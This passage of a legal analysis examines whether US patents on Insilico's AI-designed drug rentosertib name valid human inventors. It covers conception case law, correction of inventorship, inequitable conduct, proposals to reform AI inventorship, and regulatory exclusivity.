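If the software did come first, Insilico could reply that its scientists set the constraints, including the two-point pharmacophore that the finished drug matches. But Bloomberg Law's contributors warn that a court could treat entering parameters into a generative model as merely suggesting a result, which the Federal Circuit does not count as inventing. The pharmacophore is more specific than a request for something that blocks TNIK, but it leaves most of the structure open. The scientists who set it probably contributed to the idea of rentosertib without conceiving all of it.

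Insilico could also point out that people chose among many candidates. Choosing a molecule does not change its structure, so the choice alone seems weak evidence of conception. It is more useful for showing that the idea was definite and permanent, as *Burroughs Wellcome* requires. When a program returns hundreds of structures, one still has to be chosen, and somebody at Insilico chose it. The challenger would answer that Chemistry42 ranks its output, so a team that took the top result would have left that decision to the software too. Wang says that scientists do not choose this way.

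A third reply is that Insilico's scientists conceived the molecule after the program proposed it and before the laboratory made it. When they sent the structure to be synthesised, they presumably knew every atom in it and had a plan for making it. In *Burroughs Wellcome*, the court counted that kind of settled, detailed idea as conception.

*Amgen v. Chugai* supports the named inventors. The case concerned DNA that codes for erythropoietin, a protein that stimulates red blood cell production. Amgen scientist Fu-Kuen Lin isolated the DNA but did not devise its sequence, which occurs in nature. The court still treated him as the inventor of the isolated DNA, so conceiving a molecule cannot always require devising its structure. The statute's phrase "invented or discovered" also supports this conclusion.

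The challenger could reply that sequencing reveals something that already exists, while a generative program does design work that the law would credit to a person who did it. *Solvay*'s discussion of people who merely appreciate another's invention supports this reply. Bloomberg Law cites *Morgan v. Hirsch*, in which the Federal Circuit said that asking for something to be produced, without specifying what it is or how to make it, is not inventing.

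Insilico's best legal argument is that both of those cases were about inventions other people had made, and under *Thaler* a program cannot be a rival inventor. The best counterargument is that if reading a structure in a program's results is enough, conception requires almost nothing, because anyone who copied the structure would qualify.

A court might not need to settle this for rentosertib. Insilico's scientists set the design problem, picked compounds, found their faults and decided which ones to fix, and a judge could find that these acts together amount to conception. But none of them clearly shows a person thinking of the final structure, which weakens Insilico's case.

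### How the argument applies to each kind of claim

The argument is strongest against claim 5 of the '197 patent, which covers one compound and contains only its structure. Choosing the disease, the target and the laboratory tests took skill, but the claim includes none of those choices.

The genus claim in the '160 patent is easier to defend. To write a general formula, chemists and patent lawyers usually look at molecules that work and decide how far the pattern extends. A program that returns individual molecules has not done this, so Insilico could argue that people claimed a wider family than the software produced. That argument is weaker if the formula only summarises the program's output, or if the program supplied the core that all the molecules share. It also does not help defend narrower claims that name single molecules, against which a challenger could raise the same argument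 as for claim 5.

The method claim in the '078 patent is probably the safest. It covers inhibiting a kinase with a compound from a similar genus. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had not invented AZT, but they were still the inventors of its use against HIV. By the same reasoning, a person can conceive a use for a molecule that came from a program. Insilico's team apparently decided to block TNIK before Chemistry42 designed anything for it, so the purpose of the molecule came from people. PandaOmics's role matters less here, because inhibiting a kinase does not depend on who connected TNIK with lung fibrosis. A challenger would answer that AZT already existed when Burroughs Wellcome took an interest in it, whereas Insilico's compounds were new and someone had to conceive them too.

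If claim 5 fell but the genus and method claims in the older family survived, Insilico would lose roughly a year of protection, not counting any extension for time spent in trials. A generic manufacturer would therefore have to defeat all of these claims to gain much.

### One prompt and one molecule

Suppose a scientist asks a program for a drug that blocks TNIK, the program returns a single structure, and a laboratory makes it. If a challenger could prove this, a patent claim to the molecule would probably fail.

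In an even more extreme example from Sterne Kessler, the software generates a peptide (a short chain of amino acids), chooses the disease, designs the sequence of tests and specifies the assays. The research team follows its instructions and confirms its predictions. Sterne Kessler concludes that a patent on the peptide may lack a legally sufficient human inventor.

The law firm Ropes & Gray thought in October 2024 that, under the USPTO guidance then in force, neither posing a general problem nor making the proposed molecule would normally be enough to make someone an inventor. It saw an exception for unpredictable technologies, including small molecules, where a chemist might have helped to conceive the molecule if synthesis was needed to resolve real uncertainty about it. This exception is probably narrower than it sounds, because under *Burroughs Wellcome* the chemist would have to show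 that the idea itself was unsettled until the experiment succeeded.

The patent owner would do better to rely on the USPTO's 2025 guidance, although it does not bind the courts.

A more specific prompt improves the owner's position. If the scientist starts with a scaffold, a core structure that they designed and know how to make, they have conceived the scaffold. Bloomberg Law's contributors think the person running the model may also become a joint inventor of the variants it generates, provided they understand the processes and parameters behind them. This view is more generous to the operator than the USPTO's 2024 example, in which Raghu, who had run a ready-made program on data that someone else suggested, did not qualify as an inventor.

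### A chemist choosing from hundreds

Suppose the program returns 300 structures. A chemist reads through them, sends eight to the laboratory, and one becomes the drug. Lawyers disagree most about cases like this.

It can be argued that the chemist conceived the molecule, because there were only 300 possibilities and no invention until someone chose one. The chemist also knew the chosen structure in full, could say how to make it, and stuck with it. The argument against the chemist is that all 300 structures were complete before the chemist opened the file, and the 2024 guidance and *Solvay* both tend to support it.

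A chemist's reasons for choosing a structure are irrelevant to conception under *Burroughs Wellcome*, but the quality of the choice should still matter in practice. A chemist who passes over the top-ranked structure and takes number 140, because the liver would probably break down the others too fast, is plainly doing more than reading a list. Notes of that reasoning would help prove that the chemist had the structure in mind and had settled on it, though they would not make the contribution sufficient if it was the wrong kind.

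The patent would probably survive, mainly because invalidating it would have severe consequences. Much of modern drug research involves people choosing from computer-generated lists, and a judge would hesitate to hold that such molecules have no inventor when a chemist studied and selected them. But no one can be confident of that result until a court rules.

### A chemist altering the chosen molecule

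If the chemist changes the chosen structure and the patent claims the changed version, the owner is in a much better position. In its 2024 example, the USPTO credited the scientists with a similar modified compound, CID_1-mod. Ropes & Gray recommends modifying AI outputs for this reason.

Sterne Kessler makes a subtler argument for the same strategy. A patentable molecule must be new and non-obvious and have a human inventor. The person who alters an AI-designed molecule could be its inventor even if the altered molecule is new and non-obvious mainly because of the features the AI gave it, so the change would not have to be inventive on its own. The firm's examples include attaching a fatty acid so that a peptide lasts longer in the body, and swapping amino acids to make it more soluble.

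However, IPWatchdog's *The Inventorship Squeeze* (2026) points out that, under the Pannu factors, a contribution counts as significant if it supplies the features that make the claim new or non-obvious. If the AI supplied all of those features, the chemist's change may look insignificant beside them. The 2025 guidance avoids this problem when there is only one chemist, because the Pannu factors then do not apply. A court could still be suspicious of a trivial change made only to get a human name on the patent.

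Developing rentosertib involved both selecting molecules and altering them through lead optimisation. If people designed the fixes to the early molecules, Insilico has a strong case that they conceived the drug. If Chemistry42 designed the fixes and people chose among the results, the case depends on whether choosing from a list counts as conception, which is disputed.

### Who could bring a challenge, and when

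The most likely challenger is a generic drug company. In the United States, a generic company applying to sell a copy of an approved drug can claim in its application that the drug's patents are invalid. The patent owner normally sues, and the generic company argues invalidity in its defence. If the drug contains a new active ingredient, the generic company cannot file an application making this claim until four years after the drug's approval. Rentosertib has not yet been approved, so a lawsuit of this kind is unlikely before the 2030s.

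In Sterne Kessler's hypothetical, the drug has been on sale for years, its regulatory exclusivity will end in about a year, and the patent could block competitors for another decade. By then the drug's sales are known and a challenge is worth its cost. The scientists who designed the molecule may have left the company and forgotten the details.

A rival with its own TNIK inhibitor could raise the issue earlier if Insilico sued it for infringing the genus claim. So could a scientist whom Insilico had left off a patent. IPWatchdog notes that an omitted inventor can sue to be added without owning any share of the patent, and that damage to their reputation can be enough to let them sue. If the omitted inventor has transferred their rights to a competitor, the competitor may co-own the patent and so be free to use the invention. Companies buying rights to a drug may also look for such problems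 before agreeing on a price.

The USPTO offers outsiders few ways to raise the issue now. In inter partes review, its main procedure for challenging granted patents, challengers can rely only on earlier patents and publications. Post-grant review allows more grounds, but a challenger must request it within nine months of the grant, and that period has passed for all the Insilico patents discussed here.

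Steptoe expressly takes no view on whether Insilico's patents have an inventorship problem. Its post describes a possible challenge and mentions no actual one, though someone may have filed one. Sterne Kessler's warning is about a hypothetical company.

### What a challenger would have to prove

US law presumes that a patent is valid. A challenger in court must prove otherwise by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than "more likely than not". In an opinion on another issue, a Federal Circuit judge noted that a claim can be invalid under the lower standard but not the higher one (Federal Circuit, 2025).

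This helps Insilico, because the gap in the record about lead optimisation would count against the challenger. A challenger who could show only that software probably proposed rentosertib's structure would lose. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) therefore advises companies accused of infringement to use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, to find out how the patent owner used AI. A challenger to Insilico's patent would want the settings for each Chemistry42 run, the ranked output, the emails about which compounds to make, and the earliest document showing Compound 112.

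Anyone challenging the named inventors could start with Insilico's publicity, because US courts generally admit a company's own out-of-court statements as evidence against it. Steptoe quotes a press release as stating that rentosertib's "chemical structure was designed with generative AI". Wang's article may be more awkward for the company, because she is its top lawyer and was writing specifically about inventorship. She credits "our AI systems" with designing the IPF drug.

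Such statements alone are unlikely to win the case. A press release does not address conception in the legal sense, and Wang's article also describes the human decisions at length. The statements would be more useful for persuading a judge to order further disclosure and for cross-examining an inventor who played down the software at trial.

### The records Insilico says it keeps

Wang writes that the logs and memos Insilico keeps of its teams' decisions should be detailed enough to show how each named inventor satisfied the Pannu factors, especially by contributing to conception. She also recommends that companies in general have scientists and lawyers regularly review inventorship together, and that they adopt written policies on recording what people and AI systems each contributed. She does not say that Insilico has adopted these practices.

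She designed this advice for the withdrawn 2024 guidance. The records would still be useful because Insilico's patents name several people, and the Pannu factors still apply among them. They would also help with the separate question of whether anyone had the whole molecule in mind, but only if they show who thought of which structure and when. A dated drawing of Compound 112 with a note explaining a change to one of its rings might show this, but a memo crediting a chemist with "significant input on compound selection" would not.

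Such notes are less common than one might expect. Bloomberg Law's contributors observe that scientists routinely document laboratory work but have no training in recording their thought processes, computer workflows or the ideas they feed into an AI system. A memo written later with the legal test in mind is also less convincing than a working note made at the time.

### Correcting the list of inventors

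If a patent names the wrong people, its owner can have the list corrected under section 256 of the patent statute. The USPTO can make the correction if everyone involved agrees. Otherwise a court can order it after notifying and hearing "all parties concerned".

Under section 256, Insilico could ask for the list of inventors to be corrected and keep its patent if one of the five people had contributed to no claim, or if a medicinal chemist who designed the final structure had been left off. But section 256 cannot help if no human conceived the molecule, because *Thaler* prevents the company from adding the software and there is nobody else to add. Steptoe, Sterne Kessler and Crowell & Moring all reach this conclusion.

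In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, decided on 2 April 2026, the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that leaving out a coinventor invalidates a patent if the omission cannot be corrected. In 2013 the owner of Fortress, which sells railings and fences, had an idea for a new railing and developed it with a Chinese supplier, according to Schwabe's *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026). The patents named two people from Fortress. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) reports that Fortress sued Digger for infringement in 2021, and that during the case Digger learned that two employees of a Chinese company working with Fortress, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, had contributed to the design. Fortress added Lin as an inventor but could not find Huang.

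Fortress asked the court to add Huang anyway. It argued that he was not a "party concerned", because being named as an inventor could only benefit him. Judge Lourie rejected this argument. He wrote that inventors are central to the patent process even after they have signed away their rights, so the court could not add Huang without giving him notice and a chance to be heard.

The court then considered whether the patents could be valid without naming him. Section 256 provides that an error in naming inventors "shall not invalidate the patent" if it can be corrected. Lourie inferred that an error that cannot be corrected does invalidate the patent. Fortress argued that naming one true inventor was enough, because the statute grants a patent to "whoever" invents something. Lourie replied, "'Whoever' does not mean less than all." The court held both patents invalid even though Fortress had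 left the two men off by accident, as Steptoe's *Federal Circuit Holds AIA Patents Invalid for Incorrect Inventorship* notes.

In May 2026, Fortress Iron asked the court to reconsider. Its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* argues that Huang had no remaining stake in the patents, because under Chinese law his rights belonged to his employer, which had assigned them to Fortress. It warns that the ruling gives every inventor a "kill switch", because an inventor who moved to a competitor could destroy the patent by demanding to be left off it. In a footnote, Fortress discloses that it found Huang after losing the appeal and has asked the USPTO to add him. IPWatchdog was still treating the ruling as current law in late July.

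That footnote shows how Insilico's problem would differ. In *Fortress Iron*, the patents omitted a real inventor, and a more determined search found him. A challenger to Insilico would say that the patent names people who are not inventors, and if nobody conceived rentosertib, no search would find a real inventor to replace them. The sentence in section 256 covers both kinds of error, so Lourie's reasoning should extend to this one, but no court has applied it to AI. It is also unsettled whether a successful challenge would invalidate the whole patent or only the claims that lacked a human inventor.

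Even a successful correction to the list of inventors could leave the patent open to challenge. US law lets inventors file for a patent within a year of publishing their own work. Insilico may need that grace period, because it published its 2020 applications before the earliest filing in the '197 patent's family. IPWatchdog warns that a publication can count against a patent if the two have different inventors, unless the relevant parts came from the inventors on the patent. If a court changed the inventors on the '197 patent, it might therefore have to decide whether the company's own 2020 work could be used to argue that rentosertib was obvious.

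If Insilico lost its claim to the molecule, it could still seek patents on later human work. Sterne Kessler suggests patenting doses, treatment schedules, formulations, combinations with other drugs and ways of choosing the patients most likely to respond. These patents would be narrower, and some would be easier for competitors to avoid.

### Misleading the patent office

A challenger might also accuse Insilico of inequitable conduct, the legal term for deceiving the USPTO to get a patent. If a court agrees, the whole patent becomes unenforceable, and related patents can too. Correcting the named inventors afterwards does not undo this.

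In *Inline Plastics v. Lacerta*, a federal court in Massachusetts held in November 2025 that a whole family of patents on tamper-resistant food containers was unenforceable, because it found that Inline had deliberately left two outside consultants off the patents. According to IPWatchdog, the consultants' drawings from October 2002 already showed the tear strip at issue. Inline's named inventors said they had thought of it themselves, but their accounts were inconsistent and no documents supported them. The court concluded that intent to deceive was the "single most reasonable inference", the standard the Federal Circuit set in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011).

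Inline had hidden two identifiable people. Insilico would be in a different position, because nobody has settled whether a scientist who selects and tests an AI-generated molecule has conceived it. People can sign an inventor's declaration honestly and still be wrong about the law. In that case a court might find the patent invalid, but it should not find that they lied. The company also published a detailed account of the software's role in a leading journal. The paper came too late to show what Insilico was willing to tell the examiner, but it makes deception harder to infer, because a company trying to conceal the software's role would be unlikely to publish an account of it.

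The accusation would become serious if internal documents showed that the named inventors knew a program had designed rentosertib, believed the molecule therefore had no human inventor, and signed anyway. Nothing in the published record suggests that they did.

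## Who should get the credit, and proposals to change the rule

Credit for a drug can mean being named as an inventor, owning the rights, or being publicly recognised for the work. The law determines who the inventors are, and Insilico's patent on rentosertib names five people. Insilico owns the rights, which are allocated by contract. In *Data sharing and IP in AI drug discovery*, Henderson calls ownership the easier question, because companies can assign a molecule by contract but cannot use one to decide who conceived it.

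No legal rule decides who gets public recognition. In its press releases, Insilico gives much of the credit to the software. The *Nature Biotechnology* paper lists only people as authors and presents PandaOmics and Chemistry42 as methods they used. Steptoe's *An AI-Designed Drug Enters Phase III. Its Patents Name Only People* describes these authors as "Insilico scientists and inventors". Journals expect authors to answer for what they publish, which software can't do.

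Insilico benefits from praise for Chemistry42 because it sells access to the program. The program itself gains nothing, so proposals for reform are more about which patents are valid and who owns them than about fairness to a machine. Insilico owns both Chemistry42 and the patents on rentosertib, so it would probably still own the patent on the molecule under any rule that allowed one. The choice of rule matters more when a drug maker uses another company's program.

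### Keeping the human-only rule

The USPTO applies the same inventorship standard to every invention, whether or not AI was involved, and treats AI as a tool. The best argument for this position is that it fits how most laboratories have used AI. Google's head of patent policy, Laura Sheridan, told senators in June 2023 that industry practice was "well within the zone where humans are properly named as inventors", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Asks US for Guidance on Artificial Intelligence Patents* (2023). The rule also needs no new legislation, and it ensures that a court can question a person about how the invention came about.

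A 2016 decision by the USPTO's appeal board offers some support. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai*, nobody had yet conceived the active compound, and the board treated the researcher who identified it among several structures as its inventor. If software cannot legally conceive anything, a chemist who finds the one good drug in a program's output is in a similar position. Jorge Goldstein and David Holman, lawyers at Sterne Kessler, discuss the case in the law review IDEA (2026), although they want the rule changed.

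They object that the comparison with a tool such as a microscope fails when the software supplies the solution. One of their examples is a Tencent system called ORI, which reportedly designs enzymes, has them made and tested, and uses the results to design better ones. It produced a version of chitinase, an enzyme that breaks down the material in insect shells, that still works at about 85°C. Sheridan was describing industry practice in 2023, and her description will become less accurate as more laboratories adopt systems like ORI. If the courts reject the comparison, companies that relied on it could lose their patents.

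### Naming the AI as inventor

Ryan Abbott, who argued the DABUS case, has wanted the law to recognise AI inventors since at least his article *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016). In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Abbott (2023) proposed that Congress amend the patent statute so that an AI system that invents something is listed as the inventor and its owner owns the patent, with the AI itself having no rights. In written answers a month later, Abbott (2023) added that when a person and an AI conceive something together, the patent should list both.

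His best argument is that the change would make patents more honest, because the public would learn how an invention was made and nobody would have to claim work they hadn't done. He accepts that taking credit for an AI's work is not unfair to the AI, but thinks it devalues real ingenuity by equating that ingenuity with asking a machine to solve a problem. The change would also let owners whose patents named the wrong inventors correct the list by adding the software.

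Abbott's plan would make some patents harder to get. He argues that if ordinary researchers routinely use AI, the test for obviousness should assume that the person of ordinary skill does too. Where AI does most of the inventing in a field, he would go further and ask whether commonly used AI could easily reproduce the invention. He would also require applicants to disclose when AI contributed to conception, partly so that the USPTO could tell how common this is.

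Insilico might find that test harder to pass than the present one. A challenger could ask whether a chemist in early 2021, with a standard program and the published structure of TNIK, could easily have arrived at rentosertib. The answer would depend on how good other companies' software was then, and on how much the team's choice of pharmacophore narrowed the search.

The main objection to Abbott's plan concerns ownership. He would give an AI-generated invention to the system's owner by default, just as a tree's owner owns its fruit. The UK Supreme Court has rejected that reasoning for inventions. Abbott's default rule could also produce odd results in drug research. If a drug maker licensed Chemistry42 and ran it on a secret target, Insilico would own the resulting molecule by default. Abbott says the parties could agree otherwise in a contract, and most would. But contracts can be unclear,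 and a researcher who uses freely available software may have no contract with its owner that covers inventions.

It may also be hard to decide which AI to name, since Chemistry42 is a collection of models that share their results. If a patent listed "Chemistry42" as the inventor, the public would learn that software was involved, but not much about how.

### Letting owners file without naming an inventor

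Goldstein and Holman would let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming anyone as its inventor. They propose three changes to the US patent statute:

- Replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the definitions of inventor and joint inventor (section 100) and in the rules on applicants accused of taking somebody else's invention (section 135).
- Repeal section 115, which requires applications to name the inventors and the inventors to sign an oath or declaration, and remove a similar oath requirement from section 116.
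- Amend section 118 so that any legal or equitable owner of an invention can apply. An equitable owner is someone with a right to the invention who does not yet hold formal title.

The best argument for this change is that a patent would no longer be invalid for lacking a human inventor, a defect that owners cannot cure. Its validity would also no longer depend on naming everyone who contributed to the idea. The patent would still have to describe a new and non-obvious invention.

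Rentosertib is one of their examples. They think the human researchers' conception of the drug may have been incomplete without the structures the software generated, though they stress that they lack the facts for a legal opinion. They also mistake the 18 months from target to preclinical candidate for the time to Phase II.

Their antibiotic example is clearer. Generative models produced nearly 30 million structures, and filtering narrowed these to 22 compounds for laboratory work. One of them, DN1, worked well against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers set the problem and the criteria but did not know DN1's structure until the software generated it.

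Goldstein and Holman considered a smaller change, which would stop courts from invalidating a claim over an inventorship error if AI had conceived all or part of the invention. They rejected it because people would still have to be named, and some might exaggerate their contributions.

The weakest part of their plan is that it does not specify who initially owns an AI-generated invention. Today, ownership starts with the inventors. Without a human inventor, the company that ran the software, the company that built it and the company that supplied the data could all claim ownership. Abbott's default rule may be a poor one, but it does specify an owner.

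The USPTO would still need to know who the inventors were to apply other parts of the statute, such as the one-year grace period for inventors' own publications. Scientists could also lose credit, because employers would no longer have to name them. The Paris Convention, an international patent treaty the United States has joined, gives inventors the right to be mentioned in the patent, so Congress would probably have to keep some way for them to claim it.

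The proposal might also face a constitutional challenge. The US Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "authors and inventors", and James Madison defended the clause in 1788 by referring to "the claims of individuals". Goldstein and Holman reply that the clause doesn't expressly require inventors to be human, and that the court decided *Thaler* on the wording of the statute. They acknowledge that the constitutional questions are unresolved.

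### Refusing patents where nobody conceived the invention

Others would accept that some AI-generated inventions get no patent. In *Written Testimony of Joshua Landau*, submitted to Congress for a technology trade association, Landau (2024) argued that wholly human creations should remain protectable and wholly AI creations should not. He thought existing law was enough for cases in between. His position is close to current US law, which doesn't allow a patent if a court finds that no person conceived the invention.

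The best argument for refusing patents on AI-designed drugs is that patents can keep drug prices high for years. The public accepts this to get inventions that might not otherwise exist. If software can propose new molecules within days, the public has less reason to reward anyone for proposing them.

But Abbott points out that life sciences companies often bear most of their costs after the initial invention, and that patents encourage them to pay for clinical trials. A molecule that cost almost nothing to design can be as expensive to test as any other, and without a patent, the company that paid for the trials would have to compete with companies that had not.

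Refusal would also be hard to apply fairly. *Emerging Legal Terrain*, by the US law firm Fenwick, describes the point at which AI replaces the human role in inventing as an "undefined threshold". Patent offices rarely investigate who conceived an invention, so a strict rule would mostly catch applicants who were open about using AI. Abbott adds that giving human work stronger rights than AI work would encourage companies to use people even where AI was better at the job.

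### People who build general-purpose software

Under the USPTO's 2024 guidance, building an AI system could make someone an inventor of what it produced, but only if they had built it with a specific problem in mind. Joanna Wang, Insilico's general counsel, objects that good drug-design software is rarely made this way. Developers usually try to make models more accurate, or better at avoiding toxic molecules in general. Their claim to any one drug therefore gets weaker as their program becomes more widely useful.

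Wang asked the USPTO to recognise general-purpose work too. Instead, the USPTO withdrew the 2024 guidance a few months after her article appeared, which probably made it harder for software builders to qualify as inventors.

The current rule seems right about inventorship, even if it discourages developers. A programmer who improved a toxicity filter years before a project began had no idea of the drug it would produce. Abbott agrees and compares such programmers to an inventor's teachers and parents. Developers can still earn money through wages, licence fees and sometimes patents on the software, although Wang says AI methods are hard to patent. Abbott's plan would reward the company that owns the program but give its individual developers no credit.

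This becomes a practical problem when an AI company works for a drug maker. Wang explains that the client normally owns all the results in such service deals, and that buyers and licensees insist on clear ownership. But the AI company's staff often discuss the scientific plan, adapt the software to the project and interpret its output, so some of them may qualify as joint inventors. Their employer could then ask for part ownership, larger payments or royalties.

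A contract can require the staff to sign over their rights, but the patent must still name them if they are inventors. The USPTO's 2025 guidance does not solve this problem, because the Pannu factors still determine which people count as joint inventors. Wang suggests that the AI company could run its software strictly on the client's instructions, but recognises that the client would lose much of the expertise it was paying for. Alternatively, she says, the companies could agree at the start on roles, ownership and payment.

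Companies also have to decide who owns improvements to the software. Henderson gives the example of a model trained on one company's private data, then licensed to a second company for work on the second company's own drug target. Even if the contract clearly gives the second company the drug, the parties can still dispute who owns what the model learned during the project.

### Whether drug companies need patents

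Most arguments for reform assume that companies will not develop drugs without patents. Goldstein and Holman predict that doubts about inventorship will reduce investment, but they offer no evidence that this has happened. So far the human-only rule hasn't stopped large deals. Eli Lilly made its deal with Insilico almost four years after *Thaler*. Investors may still become more cautious if a court invalidates an important AI drug patent.

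Drug companies also have protection that does not depend on who invented the molecule. When regulators approve a new drug, they give its maker a period of exclusivity, during which generic manufacturers cannot rely on the maker's trial results to get copies approved. Drugs for rare diseases, known as orphan drugs, can get a stronger form. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave rentosertib orphan status for IPF in 2023, so the drug could qualify if the FDA approves it.

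| Protection | What it prevents | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Others making, using or selling what it claims | 20 years from filing, with up to 5 more for one patent on a new drug | 20 years from filing, with up to 5 more for a new drug |
| Exclusivity for a new small-molecule drug | Generic makers relying on the first company's trial data | 5 years from approval, or 4 if the generic maker challenges a patent | 8 years before a generic maker can apply and 10 before it can sell; 11 if the drug gains an important new use |
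| Orphan exclusivity | Approval of the same drug for the same disease; in the EU, also of similar drugs | 7 years from approval | 10 years from approval |
| Trade secrecy | Others using secret information they obtained improperly | As long as it stays secret | As long as it stays secret |

In December 2025, negotiators agreed to cut the standard EU period from ten years to nine, with extensions for drugs that meet certain conditions.

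If rentosertib were approved in the United States and Europe in 2031, its standard US exclusivity would end in 2036 and its US orphan exclusivity in 2038, while the US patent on the molecule would last until at least 2041. In Europe, ten years of exclusivity would also run until 2041, about when a European patent from the same family would expire without an extension. If Insilico lost the patent, it would therefore lose several years of protection in the United States, but perhaps little in Europe unless it had expected an extension.

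Exclusivity has gaps that a patent would fill. Standard exclusivity does not stop a rival that pays for its own full set of trials. Neither standard nor orphan exclusivity begins until approval, so a rival could develop the same molecule at the same time, and might reach the market first and win the orphan exclusivity itself.

The delay matters most to companies that sell drug candidates before approval, as Insilico does, because exclusivity that may begin years later is worth less to a buyer. Elluru (2023), in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Ms. Rama Elluru*, told the Senate that patents are often a company's only currency, especially if the company is small.

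Trade secrecy can't fully replace drug patents. A company can keep its software and data secret, but it has to tell regulators what is in a drug, and chemists can analyse a tablet once it is on sale. Goldstein and Holman warn that weak patents would lead to more secrecy, but concede that secrecy is not always possible for drugs. Insilico's president, Alex Aliper, said in an article reposted by Verseon, *AI for drug discovery is booming, but who owns the patents?*, that "everybody patents molecules," but "for algorithms, it's a choice."

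Even a valid patent may protect less than it used to, because a patent on one compound does not stop a rival from using AI to find a different one that works as well. *AI and Drug Patents* (Quinn, 2026) introduces a discussion of "super-fast followers", competitors that can quickly analyse a published invention and file patents on related molecules.

Patents therefore probably do matter for funding trials and selling drug candidates before approval, but this is a reason to protect whoever pays for development rather than to reward a particular inventor. Longer exclusivity could provide that protection without anyone having to decide who conceived the molecule. Abbott expects such a shift to become necessary if AI eventually makes most inventions obvious. However, exclusivity does not depend on a drug being inventive, so longer periods could keep prices high for drugs that did not deserve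 a patent.

### How copyright law handles the same problem

The US Copyright Office refuses to register works that AI generated without a human author. Thaler challenged this policy over a picture he said his software had made by itself. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Wang, Hao and Chen (2026) report in *International perspectives on AI-driven pharmaceutical IP challenges* that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. They describe this as settling the question of AI inventorship too, but the case was about copyright, and the Court does not decide an issue by declining to hear an appeal.

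Copyright law can protect what a person contributed to a work without protecting what the software did. In 2023 the Copyright Office protected the text and arrangement of a comic book but not the individual images, which the author had made with an AI program. A patent claim to a single molecule cannot be divided this way, so if no person conceived the molecule, the owner cannot keep part of the claim.

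Copyright law can also give rights directly to a company. US law treats an employer as the author of what its employees write as part of their jobs, although a person still has to do the writing. Abbott noted in 2023 that British law went further by protecting computer-generated works that had no human author, giving the rights to whoever had made the arrangements necessary for the work. A similar rule for patents would provide a first owner for an invention without a human inventor, which Goldstein and Holman's plan does not.

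Insilico can't change rentosertib's structure to strengthen its patent, because its trial results apply only to the molecule that patients took. A film studio worried about an AI-generated scene, by contrast, can have an artist redraw it before release.
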